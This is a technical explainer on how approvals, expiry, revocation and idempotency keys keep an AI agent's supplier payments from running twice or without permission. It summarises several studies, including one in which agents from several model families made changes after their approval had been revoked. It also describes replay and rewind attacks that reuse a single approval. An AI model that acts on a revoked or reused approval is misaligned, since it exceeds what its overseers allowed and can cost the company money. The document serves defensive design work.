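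Providers may skip strong authentication in some cases, including payments to payees on a list the payer has already confirmed, later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and payments through some dedicated corporate systems. A company therefore can't assume that its bank will ask for a fresh code every time its agent pays a supplier, but the Regulation is still a precedent for how to design an approval.

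### Checking the result as well as the request

A digest can confirm that the request matches the approval, but the request may have effects that it doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, also compares the approval with what actually changed. In their example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger, a piece of code that runs automatically when a row changes, and this one also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The approved outcome *A* and the observed outcome *E* are then:

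A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, insert notification}

EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry and one occurrence of the operation. If someone blocks the supplier after the approval, the state has changed and the approval is no longer valid. Just before the first step with an effect, the system atomically claims the occurrence. This gives the caller a one-time right to execute, so a competing program that presents the same approval cannot use it to execute.

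The system then runs the change in a database transaction without committing it, and converts *A* and *E* to the same canonical form. It commits if the two are equal and it can account for every change, and rolls everything back if they differ or the evidence is incomplete. It saves the decision so that later steps can't treat a rejected change as a success.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, running each three times. For 12 tasks, they worked out the approved result in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. For a larger set of 206, they used the saved result of an earlier fault-free run. They compared EffectMatch with running the calls directly and with a simpler system that discards its changes if a tool returns an error.

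| Runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, no fault: correct results saved | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| 12 tasks, four kinds of fault: wrong results saved | 117 of 144 | 117 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| 206 tasks, no fault: correct results saved | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
| 206 tasks, missing write: wrong results saved | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
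| 206 tasks, duplicate write: wrong results saved | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

On three database tasks, EffectMatch also rejected all 27 runs in which triggers altered the result. AgentSpec, a system that checks calls against written rules, let all 27 through because the calls themselves were unchanged.

EffectMatch got perfect scores partly because the tests always gave it a correct description of the approved result, and the faults changed data it monitored. In practice, someone has to specify the expected result for each kind of operation, and an error in that specification would become part of the approval.

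The approval binding mattered separately from the comparison of results. When Zhang and colleagues removed the one-time right, all 20 replayed requests produced a duplicate effect. When they removed the check on where the approval came from, the system accepted all 20 approvals from the wrong source, and the changes matched what those approvals described.

Another test shows that an approver can learn little from the request alone. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the approver for 38 pairs of operations. Both operations in a pair came with identical information, but one would have a hidden effect. The model approved 8 pairs and withheld approval from 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and held up 30 harmless operations. A careful person with the same information would face the same limit. Checking the results after execution distinguished the two operations in all 38 pairs.

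The checks added little time, with a median of about one millisecond on 18 of the business tasks. For a set of database operations, checking that no change could escape observation raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. In 54 runs with live agents, EffectMatch at first saved the correct result in 51. Zhang and colleagues then corrected how the system finished a run and repeated the other three, which succeeded.

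EffectMatch can't hold the $500 payment open for inspection, because another company's service moves the money. For such services, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved outcome, sends it and reads back the result. If something is wrong, it can stop later steps but can't recall the money. Holding a change open works better for the company's own entries for invoice 1042, which are in a database the company controls.

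### How runtimes store a pending approval

A runtime, the software that executes an agent's steps, usually has to save its state while it waits for a person to answer. Documentation for three common products describes how they store the question and how long they wait.

| Runtime | What it stores while waiting | Limit on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workflows | The paused workflow | Set by the developer, seven days in the example |
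| AWS Step Functions | The paused task, identified by a random token | One year for the whole run, unless the developer sets a shorter limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The paused run, including the tool calls that need approval | None described |

A sample workflow in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* checks an expense, waits up to seven days for a decision, and then processes the expense using the result of the first check. A developer who adapts it for supplier payments should check the preconditions again after the wait. The sample also stores 0 as the amount in the list of pending approvals, with a comment that the real amount would come from the workflow. If the developer copies this line unchanged, the clerk will see a request for $0.

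Cloudflare also has an experimental product, Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program and the runtime pauses it before any call that needs approval. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that the runtime saves the call's exact method and arguments. After approval, the runtime replays the program using saved results, much as Temporal does, and stops with an error if a call's arguments have changed. This ties the approval to exact arguments, similar to a digest. But if the program looked up invoice 1042 before the pause, the replay normally returns the saved result instead of looking it up again. The precondition check should therefore be inside the payment tool, which runs only after approval. Paused programs stay in storage until the developer's maintenance code expires them.

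AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes a task that waits until another program returns its token. An example sets `HeartbeatSeconds` to 600, so the task fails if no valid token arrives within ten minutes. After a timeout, Step Functions generates a new token.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how to save a paused run as text, including any approvals already given, then store it in a database and resume it later. A person can approve one call or choose `alwaysApprove`, which approves the same tool for the rest of the run, even after the program saves and reloads it. For a payment tool, this comes close to approving a goal, since later calls may have a different payee or amount. OpenAI also recommends storing a version number for the developer's code with the paused run, in case the code changes before someone answers the approval request.

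The timeouts in the table limit how long a runtime waits for an answer, not how long an approval remains valid. To make approvals expire, a developer has to store `expires_at` and check it in the tool wrapper.

### Choosing how long an approval lasts

The lecture gives no evidence for its 15-minute approval period, and the right period depends on the operation. It has to be long enough to cover ordinary delays. The retry policy for invoice 1042 allows ten minutes from the first attempt. If the clerk approves at 11:55 and the first attempt goes out at 12:00, the approval and the retry period both end at 12:10. If the first attempt went out at 12:03, the approval would expire three minutes before the retry deadline.

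The longer an approval stays valid, the more time the facts behind it have to change. Suppose 2% of invoices change in some important way over 30 days, at a steady rate. About 470 in every 100,000 would change within seven days of approval, but fewer than one in 100,000 would change within 15 minutes.

Preconditions can catch many of these changes, however long the approval lasts. A credit note appears in the accounts, so trusted code will find it whether it checks after 15 minutes or a week. Expiry is most useful for facts that trusted code can't look up. For example, the clerk may hear by phone that the goods arrived damaged and forget about the approval. The more an operation depends on such facts, and the harder it is to reverse, the sooner its approval should expire.

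When approvals expire quickly, people have to answer more requests. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to fatigue and rubber-stamp approvals. A five-minute approval given without checking protects the company less than a one-hour approval given after a proper review. Asking later often helps more than extending the expiry. If the agent finishes its checks first and asks only when the payment is ready to send, 15 minutes will usually be enough. A clerk can also approve 40 invoices on one screen, as long as each payment has its own record and single-use number.

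For routine operations, AWS allows standing approvals, which cover future operations of the same kind. It recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or form of arguments, and making it easy to revoke. It also recommends that higher-risk operations either be ineligible or need confirming again at set intervals. Similarly, under the EU Regulation, a provider may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only while the payer stays within a total of €100 or five payments in a row since the last authentication. A company could also make a standing approval expire after a certain amount of money has been spent, as well as after a certain time.

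Some reasonable starting points, which a team should adjust to its own risks, are:

| Operation | Expiry |
|---|---|
| Pay $500 to a known supplier | 15 minutes |
| Make the first payment to a new supplier | 15 minutes, with two approvers |
| Deploy a reviewed version of some software | One hour, or as soon as the code changes |
| Pay a $40 monthly subscription | Three months, for the same payee and amount, up to $120 in total |

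## Checking the approval when a retry comes late

The approval record for invoice 1042 contains a single-use number, so that one decision by a clerk can't authorise two payments. Suppose trusted code accepts that number for the first attempt, and the request times out. When the retry policy resends the request 20 seconds later, the number is already on the list of used ones, so a literal check rejects the retry. But the retry is part of the same use of the approval, because both attempts are for the one payment the clerk permitted.

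Issuing a fresh approval token for each retry can let an agent repeat an action that was approved only once. A token is a piece of data that a caller presents as proof of permission. Each token works only once, but nothing limits how many tokens one decision can produce. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this failure semantic replay and give the example of a $500 transfer in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. An agent uses one token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent asks again, receives a second token and transfers another $500, so one confirmation has paid out $1,000 without either token being reused.

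### How CapLease counts uses

Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the decision instead of uses of the token. It takes over after other software has checked that the action is permitted, and it identifies an authorization by three things:

α = (σ, e, b)

The action identity σ covers the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation event *e* is the clerk's authenticated decision about the action on the screen. The budget *b* is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for invoice 1042.

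CapLease stores the executing agent, its session and the policy version in separate fields, so handing the payment to another agent or starting a new session doesn't create permission for another payment. The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and *e*, so a repeated request for permission returns the existing record. This works only if one decision always has the same event identifier. If the clerk's browser submitted the approval form twice and the page recorded two events, CapLease would treat them as two decisions.

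Each unit of the budget has its own state:

| State | Meaning for invoice 1042 | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The clerk has approved the payment, and no attempt has started | Prepare the payment, or revoke the approval |
| Prepared | Trusted code has admitted the payment and may have sent it | Resend with the same key, or commit |
| Committed | The service has returned a receipt with the matching key | Nothing more |
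| Revoked | Someone withdrew the approval before preparation | Nothing more |

Before moving a unit from issued to prepared, the software checks the arguments, the executing agent, the expiry time and the policy version. The move itself is a single atomic step, so if two workers try it at once, only one succeeds. The same step produces the idempotency key:

*k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool)

Here H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, *j* is the number of the unit, and ‖ joins the values. None of them changes when the model rewords its call or a worker restarts. A budget of two for a pair of identical gift cards would give two keys, one for each value of *j*.

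If the payment request times out, its unit stays in the prepared state. Recovery resends the request with key *k* and doesn't take another unit from the budget. When the receipt arrives, the software checks the key and marks the unit committed.

Xu and colleagues express the guarantee as a chain of limits:

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ *b*

CapLease by itself ensures that the number of units issued doesn't exceed the budget and that the number admitted for execution doesn't exceed the number issued. Keeping the number of effects within the number admitted also requires a service that honours the idempotency key. Without one, trusted code could admit the $500 payment once, send it three times and pay the supplier $1,500.

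### Tests of CapLease

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents ask for the same action again. They tested 282 high-risk actions with four uncertain outcomes and three model families, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
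| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These figures count requests, and a second request is harmless if the layer below recognises it as a repeat. The baseline that tracked only token identifiers rejected every used token, but it didn't recognise repeated requests and issued a new token for all 4,036 of them.

In another test, 282 scripted workflows each included changed arguments, a request for a fresh token and an attempt to use the same token twice. The table gives the share that got through.

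| System | Changed arguments | Fresh token for the same decision | Same token twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP, single-use grants for an exact operation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Permission check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SUDP's result is the most instructive because its grants, like the approval record for invoice 1042, are tied to exact arguments and can be used only once. Those limits don't stop the system from issuing another grant for the same confirmation.

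Xu and colleagues then ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted the process at one of twelve points. With a service that honoured keys, no used authorization became available again, no unit was admitted twice and no effect occurred twice. Every prepared operation was also recoverable, so the system didn't avoid these failures by refusing to continue. In a control test with a service that ignored keys, duplicates appeared when the process stopped between the effect and the receipt.

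The Server Ledger in the table stores the same records and applies the same state changes as CapLease, but it keeps them on a server and gives the executor only a reference. CapLease also gives the executor a signed copy of the details. The two designs performed equally well in every replay and recovery test, so a team can get this protection from an ordinary database table with the right uniqueness rule and atomic updates, without a new kind of token. The preparation and commit steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

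The zeros depend on correct descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe execution. The system also needs rules for each tool to recognise equivalent calls. These rules reduced the share of pairs of equivalent calls that it mistook for different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### What an expired approval still permits

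CapLease checks an approval's expiry time before preparation. Xu and colleagues describe no second check during recovery, which continues with the existing key, so an approval that expires after the first attempt still covers later attempts. Other designs treat such an approval more strictly.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language in which a reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call. Just before running the tool, the software marks the permit as used and deducts the call from a quota. It restores neither if the call fails, even when the outcome is unknown, so a retry needs a fresh permit and enough remaining quota. An identical call from a new step in the agent's work also needs a new permit. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that each permit leads to at most one dispatch, even if the tool fails.

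Shivakumar and colleagues also examined Dyad, an open-source program for building apps, which instead returns a message to the user's quota if sending it fails. That is reasonable for chat messages, but a payment system that made an approval usable again after every timeout would permit a second $500 payment whenever the first had gone through and only the reply was lost.

The sample code in the UT Austin lecture, the source of the 15-minute limit in the previous section, rechecks everything just before execution and accepts the single-use number only once. If this code ran before every attempt, it would refuse a retry after 20 seconds because the first attempt had already used the number, even though the approval still had minutes left.

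| Rule | Effect of the first attempt | Retry within the 15 minutes | Retry after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLease | Fixes the authority for all attempts with this key | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agenra | Uses up the permit, even if the call fails | Needs a new permit and spare quota | Needs a new permit and spare quota |
| Texas lecture, applied to each attempt | Uses up the single-use number | Refused by the sample code | Refused, needs a new approval |

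The best argument for CapLease's rule is that the clerk has already decided and the budget still limits the company to one payment. If the service honours the key, asking the clerk again adds delay without preventing a duplicate. But the rule weakens the expiry time, as the earlier example of damaged goods shows. A clerk who hears about the damage at 10:20 and knows the approval expired at 10:15 sees no reason to revoke it. A retry at 10:40 would then make a payment the clerk believed could no longer happen.

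Agenra's rule avoids that, but it requires a person's approval after every timeout, including the many that a retry would resolve within seconds. A fresh permit also doesn't link the new request to the old one. If the second request has a different idempotency key, a clerk who approves it may unknowingly approve a second payment.

For supplier payments, combining a single-use number with an expiry time works better. Trusted code should record which operation used the number, not just that it was used. Attempts at that operation can then share the approval until it expires, and no other operation can use it. After expiry, trusted code needs a new approval before sending anything, but it keeps the operation and its idempotency key.

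### Authority at acceptance and at commit

The expiry time is also ambiguous because a payment request can be sent before 10:15 and take effect afterwards. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check it when the request takes effect, which they call the commit.

Suppose the approval expires at 10:15, and the payment service accepts the $500 request at 10:05, holds it in a queue and moves the money at 10:20. The payment is valid if authority is only required at acceptance, but five minutes too late if it's required at commit, when the money moves. Trusted code can't enforce the commit rule on its own because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a local program can't promise to cancel a request that another service has accepted, unless that service offers a way to do it. In one of their simulated cases, the service didn't check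 authority at commit, and the effect took place after the authority had expired. They counted this as a violation even though the task's goal had been met.

A company should therefore choose a rule that its payment service can enforce. If the service accepts a "do not execute after" time with each payment, trusted code can set it to 10:15. If not, the company should word the approval as permission to send the request until 10:15, and make sure the clerk knows that the money may move later.

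For a system that the company controls, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authority in the same atomic step as the write. If one database holds both the approval and the invoice, a lock is enough. If they are in different services, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact effect, and the other service uses it up as part of the write. The reservation remains valid even if someone revokes the approval in the meantime, so the write can still happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest clock error. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that limit is 62 seconds.

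### A payment approved at 10:00 and recovered at 10:40

In the following timeline, the machine running trusted code fails just after the payment request times out. The payment service keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours.

| Time | Event | Approval | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The clerk approves the payment for 15 minutes | Valid | Stored with the operation |
| 10:05:00 | Trusted code sends the $500 request | Valid | Sent |
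| 10:05:30 | The request times out, and the machine fails | Valid | Protects a resend |
| 10:15 | | Expires | Protects a resend |
| 10:40 | The machine restarts and finds the operation unconfirmed | Expired | Protects a resend |
| 10:05 the next day | | Expired | The service may delete it |

At 10:40, resending the request with its original key can look like a harmless way to ask what happened. But the request is still an instruction to pay, and its effect depends on what happened to the first copy:

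| First request | Resend at 10:40 | Resend at 10:40 the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | Pays the supplier for the first time | Pays the supplier for the first time |
| Paid, but the reply went missing | Returns the original payment number | May pay another $500 |
| Still in flight | Leads to one payment, whichever copy arrives first | May lead to two payments |

The approval matters in the top row, where a resend at 10:40 would create the payment 25 minutes after the clerk's permission ended at 10:15. The key limits the number of payments but can't show whether anyone still wants one.

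A read-back doesn't have this problem, because it can't create a payment. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) treats looking up a past effect and sending a new request as separate permissions, and allows lookups after the permission to write has ended. Trusted code should likewise have its own read access to the payment service, so that it can still look for the payment after the approval expires. If the read-back at 10:40 finds the payment, trusted code can record it as confirmed without asking the clerk, because the request went out while the approval was valid.

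The procedure for a late recovery then has four steps:

1. **Read back.** If the payment exists, record it and stop.
2. **Compare the facts.** Check the preconditions in the approval against the company's current records. If a relevant one has changed, don't resend.
3. **Check the key.** If it is close to the end of its retention period, don't resend.
4. **Check the approval.** If it has expired, ask for a new one for the same operation. Once there is a valid approval, resend the stored request with the original key.

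In code, it might look like this:

```python
def resume_payment(operation):
    found = check_payment(operation)      # Read-only.
    if found == TRUE:
        return mark_confirmed(operation)

    key_usable = now() < (operation.first_sent_at
                          + KEY_RETENTION - SAFETY_MARGIN)

    if facts_changed(operation) or not key_usable:
        if found == FALSE:                # No payment, and none can follow.
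            return close_and_propose_new_operation(operation)
        return hold_for_person(operation)

    approval = find_valid_approval(operation)
    if approval is None:
        return request_renewal(operation) # Same operation, same key.

    record_attempt(operation, approval)   # Saved before sending.
    return send_stored_request(operation)
```

`check_payment` is the verifier from the section on recovery without keys, so `found` will often be unknown at 10:40. An unknown result blocks a replacement payment, but it doesn't block the resend while the key is usable and the facts are the same.

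### Renewing the approval and keeping the key

When trusted code asks the clerk to renew the approval, the question should describe the earlier attempt. It might read: "We sent this $500 payment for invoice 1042 at 10:05 and don't know whether it went through. Send the same request again?" The screen can add that the payment service will recognise the request as a repeat until 10:05 tomorrow. A clerk who saw only "Pay $500 for invoice 1042?" might refuse because they remembered already approving it, or might answer without learning that the payment may have gone through.

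The renewed approval has a new single-use number, decision time and expiry time. It refers to the same operation, so the digest, the stored request and the idempotency key stay the same.

CapLease computes the key from the record's identifier, and a new confirmation event creates a new record. If trusted code stored the 10:41 renewal as a new confirmation, the payment would get a new key. The service would then treat the resend as a separate payment, and the supplier could receive $1,000 with two valid approvals on file. A developer who copies CapLease therefore has to tie the key to the operation instead, for example by having trusted code generate a random value and store it in the operation record. A renewal then adds an approval to that record without changing the key.

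An operation with several approvals is also open to an error that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. Suppose the clerk approves the payment, someone edits the invoice, and the clerk approves the edited version but then revokes that second approval. That leaves only the first approval, which hasn't expired but relied on the old invoice. If the code checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current invoice, the first approval passes one check and the revoked approval passes the other. `find_valid_approval` must therefore find a single approval that passes every check.

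Marla and Bhatnagar's results show why trusted code needs to check the key and the approval separately. They scripted a refund on two frameworks, LangGraph and Temporal, and varied when the interruption came, when permission ended and what the service guaranteed. Some services recognised repeated keys for a limited time, some only answered queries, and some did neither. They ran 336 cases without a language model. The table gives the results for each framework, which were the same for both.

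| Recovery rule | Cases that followed the benchmark's rules, out of 42 | Reported successes | Verified completions | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old permission, send a new key | 30 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Check the current permission, send a new key | 36 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Keep the old permission, send the same key | 31 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
| Look up the earlier request, never resend | 42 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

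Another 15 cases under each rule ended in a correct refusal, for example because the permission had ended before the refund started. Checking the current permission stopped refunds after revocation, but six still-authorised retries produced duplicates because they had new keys. Keeping the same key prevented some duplicates, but nine cases still had too many refunds because the service had never supported keys or had deleted the key. Under this same-key rule, six resends also went out without current permission.

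The benchmark requires current permission for every repeated request, which is stricter than CapLease's rule. Marla and Bhatnagar say that a system which allows resending under an earlier grant should be judged by its own rules. They didn't test the combination recommended here, a current permission with the original key. The rule that never resends scores best, but none of the schedules they list includes a request that is permanently lost after sending. In that case, this rule would leave the supplier unpaid.

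### When the facts have changed

Suppose a clerk enters the $50 credit note from the earlier examples at 10:30. Renewing the approval at 10:40 would only authorise a $500 payment that nobody wants any more. The $450 payment has to wait until trusted code has resolved the $500 attempt.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) builds this restriction into the authorization itself. When an attempt's outcome is unknown, the system keeps the original reservation open and allows at most one successor. The successor can start only after there is evidence that the earlier attempt had no effect and the service has blocked that attempt from taking effect later (fencing). In tests, a local prototype blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The tests were small and used a service that provides the necessary evidence, which a payment company may not do.

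For invoice 1042, trusted code should therefore ask the clerk to approve $450 only after confirming that the $500 attempt is dead.

After the key's retention period ends, trusted code still needs the same kind of evidence before resending, because a new approval at 10:40 the next day can't make a resend safe. The code should ask the clerk to help find out what happened instead of offering a button that sends the money again.

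Approvals and keys can also expire at almost the same time. If the clerk renews the approval at 9:55 the next day, it lasts until 10:10, but the key may stop working at 10:05. A request sent at 10:04:50 could arrive just after the service deletes the key. The safety margin in the code should be longer than the longest time a request might take to arrive. If nobody knows that time, an hour or more is sensible for a 24-hour key, but not a guarantee.

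### Revocation during the delay

Suppose the clerk revokes the approval at 10:10, five minutes after the first attempt. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking a grant blocks a retry but doesn't establish whether the service completed the original request. The screen should therefore show the clerk a message such as "No further attempts will be made. The request sent at 10:05 may still pay the supplier," rather than just "Payment cancelled", which could be false.

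CapLease orders revocation and preparation in the same database. If the revocation comes first, the payment can't start. If preparation comes first, recovery continues with the existing key, so a revocation at 10:10 wouldn't stop a resend at 10:40. This makes sense if the payment probably went through already, but if the first request was lost, the resend would make a payment that the clerk had cancelled. For supplier payments, trusted code should make no further attempts after a revocation and continue only with read-backs. To try to stop the original request, the company should use the service's cancellation function, if there is one, and record the cancellation as a separate operation.

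The agent can't be relied on to notice a revocation. Santos-Grueiro tested this by changing an approval or a related fact while agents were working on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others a notice, and in others a tool for checking the current status. Each model had 36 unprotected runs of each kind, and the table counts those in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised effect.

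| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5's counts cover fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests. A clear notice was enough for the stronger models, but a status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12. The agent couldn't see some of the silent changes, so carelessness doesn't explain all of these results. Still, they show that the component sending the request has to check the approval itself.

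Frameworks may not recheck the approval either. According to Santos-Grueiro, the approval features in LangChain and the OpenHands SDK run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside state. When the tool runs, the version of OpenAI's Agents SDK in the study looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and arguments. With all of these frameworks, the wrapper around the payment tool is still the right place to check whether the clerk has changed their mind.

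### Changed permissions and policies

The company might lower the agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $400 at 10:08, or remove its access to the operating account, while the clerk's approval is still valid. Trusted code should apply the new rule to any attempt after that time, because an approval never overrides company policy. The operation record should also show which version of the permission covered each attempt, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends. An auditor can then see that the 10:05 attempt was within the limit at the time.

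The wrapper's access token for the payment service is separate from the clerk's approval. The token may expire at 10:30, and trusted code can usually renew it automatically. Renewing it lets the wrapper send the next request but doesn't renew the approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns about the reverse case, in which a token is still valid after its task is over.

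A developer asked on the forum for Temporal, a workflow engine, how to recheck permissions after a workflow had waited minutes or hours for a person. The answer in *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows* was to put the check in the same activity as the action. If the check is a separate step, permissions can change between the check and the payment. On replay, Temporal could also return an "authorised" result saved at 10:04 as if it were still current at 10:40. If the payment activity contains the check, every attempt runs it again. When the check fails, the activity should raise an error that Temporal won't retry.

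The developer replied that the check, like an approval's preconditions, should cover only what matters to the action. A new company rule about travel expenses shouldn't block the payment of invoice 1042.

### When the approver does not answer

The clerk may be at lunch at 10:41. As with any handoff, trusted code must not treat silence as permission to pay, but it can pass the request to another authorised person after a set time. If the company allows emergency access, it should require stronger identification, logging and a later review, according to the Texas lecture. Zhu and colleagues note that an operator may not respond before the business deadline, so the agent should report when the invoice is due and that the payment is still unresolved.

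A request for renewal needs its own deadline. Cloudflare describes approval steps that can wait for months or longer, but in this example a "yes" the next afternoon arrives after the key has expired. When the answer comes, trusted code should run the whole procedure again, starting with the read-back, instead of going straight to the resend, because the payment may have appeared in the meantime. In that case, the clerk's answer isn't needed.

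Reading back first also means fewer approval requests, because payments that have already gone through don't need one. That matters after an outage leaves many payments unconfirmed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests encourage people to choose broad "remember my approval" options.

The agent also needs a reason when trusted code refuses to resend. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues on 100 tasks under attack, agents completed 9 safely when given a plain refusal, 37 with a structured explanation, and 55 with guidance on planning around the reason. For the late payment, the result could state that the approval expired at 10:15, that a renewal request is waiting for the clerk, and that the agent can continue with other invoices.

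### Approvals after a restore

A user may rewind the agent to 10:01, when it had the clerk's approval but hadn't yet sent the payment. If the only record that the approval had been used was in the agent's saved state, the rewind would erase it. Zheng and colleagues call this authority resurrection. In their example, a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out. An employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and directs it to use that approval for something else.

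Trusted code prevents this by storing each approval's use with the operation record, outside any checkpoint. If the agent tries to use the approval for invoice 1043 after the rewind, the digest doesn't match and the single-use number already belongs to another operation.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) examines whether a workflow that pauses for approval uses the answer exactly once when it resumes, and whether a different answer leads to a different branch. If the clerk rejects the payment and someone restores the run to a point before the rejection, the old rejection should stay in the record and the new run should need a new answer. Otherwise a user could keep rewinding until the clerk clicks "Approve".

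None of this protects against restoring the database from a backup, because CapLease's guarantee depends on its ledger never going back to an earlier state. If an administrator restores a backup from 10:02, the approval looks unused and the record of the 10:05 attempt is gone. If the backup contains the operation record, it also contains the original key, so a resend is still safe at the service. If the record was created after the backup, trusted code would generate a new key and could pay twice. After such a restore, trusted code should suspend every approval issued before the restore, compare the company's records with the payment service's list of payments, and ask for new approvals only for invoices that are still unpaid and have no request in flight.

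## Testing whether the system retries safely

An ordinary test of the payment agent checks whether the supplier has been paid for invoice 1042 by the end of the run. The agent passes if it pays twice and then recovers the extra $500. It also passes if it sends a second request without protection against a duplicate payment and the first request happened to be lost, although the supplier could have been paid $1,000 in total if the first request had gone through.

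In Li's comparison of retry code, agents completed almost every task however many duplicates they caused, so completion rates did not reveal the duplicates. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on airline tasks and found hidden policy failures in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed data, even when the final state was correct.

### Causing the fault at the service

The test should cause the fault between the client and the payment service, where a real one would occur. If a developer instead writes "payment timed out" into the model's conversation, the test skips the client library, whose silent retries may pay the supplier twice.

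One way to test whether the system retries safely is to put a proxy, a program that passes requests on, in front of the service's test account. The proxy can discard a request, hold it for 90 seconds, forward it twice, or forward it and discard the reply. It can't make a real service expire an idempotency key, so testing key expiry requires a simulated service with an adjustable clock.

LIMBO attaches each fault to a particular call, such as the first charge to a given customer. If the agent's first request is invalid, the service returns its real error and LIMBO saves the fault for the next matching call. If a request is still in flight when the agent finishes, it takes effect before grading. Otherwise, a test that ended after one minute would miss a payment that arrived after 90 seconds.

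The test also has to confirm that the fault happened. In the crash study described earlier, Xu planned 500 trials on each of two platforms. A reply was supposed to be lost or delayed in these trials, but Xu had no direct record of either fault. Xu classed the trials as unknown and ran a new set, logging each fault.

### Running the same test in two worlds

A retry test needs two faulted runs, one in which the proxy discards the request and one in which it discards the reply. Code that resends every payment without checking would pass the first run, and code that never resends would pass the second. Running both catches both mistakes, as long as the caller can't tell the two faults apart until it gathers more evidence.

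Sun (2026) used such pairs in *Did It Happen?*, a benchmark with 81 software-engineering templates. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun left out lagging lookups and partly finished writes. LIMBO uses the same kind of pairs and adds late commits and redelivery. Its simulated clock advances by the same amount in both worlds, so the agent can't tell from the time which world it is in.

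*UndoBench* pairs each faulted run with a fault-free run of the same task, using the same random seed. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't have done the task anyway. If *C* is 1 when the fault-free run succeeds and *F* is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the conditional recovery rate is:

CRSR = Σ *CF* / Σ *C*

In the main study, two small Llama models ran 12 workflows in which a reply was lost, for 2,880 pairs of runs. The agent recovered from the fault in 1,124 of the 2,406 pairs where the fault-free run succeeded, which is the 46.7% mentioned earlier. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would have given 39.0%.

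UndoBench also shows why a test suite should inject faults at several points. The table gives the conditional recovery rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four multi-step workflows.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Send a key with every change | 77% | 0% | 46% |
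| Look up the effect before resending | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If the suite had only cut connections before the request arrived, the three methods would have looked equally good. The idempotency keys made little difference here because none of the four services recognised them. When the researchers added key support to all 12 workflows, the recovery rate after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

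Idempotency keys on individual calls can't repair a job that stopped halfway. The lookup method recovered only one of the four workflows after such a fault. In that workflow, a public query showed that the new cloud service already existed, so the agent could go on to the next step. For invoice 1042, the equivalent test interrupts the work after the payment but before the entry in the company's accounts.

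### Counting effects and judging decisions

To count payments, the test needs a ledger that neither the agent nor trusted code can read or change. The company's own operation records are unsuitable because a crash may leave them incomplete.

For each required effect *j*, LIMBO's grader records *x*ⱼ, the number of times the effect occurred, including any that were later undone, and ℓⱼ, the number still in effect at the end. The task succeeds if every ℓⱼ reaches its required value and the agent hasn't damaged unrelated records, for example by refunding the wrong charge. Exactly-once success also requires that no *x*ⱼ exceed its required value.

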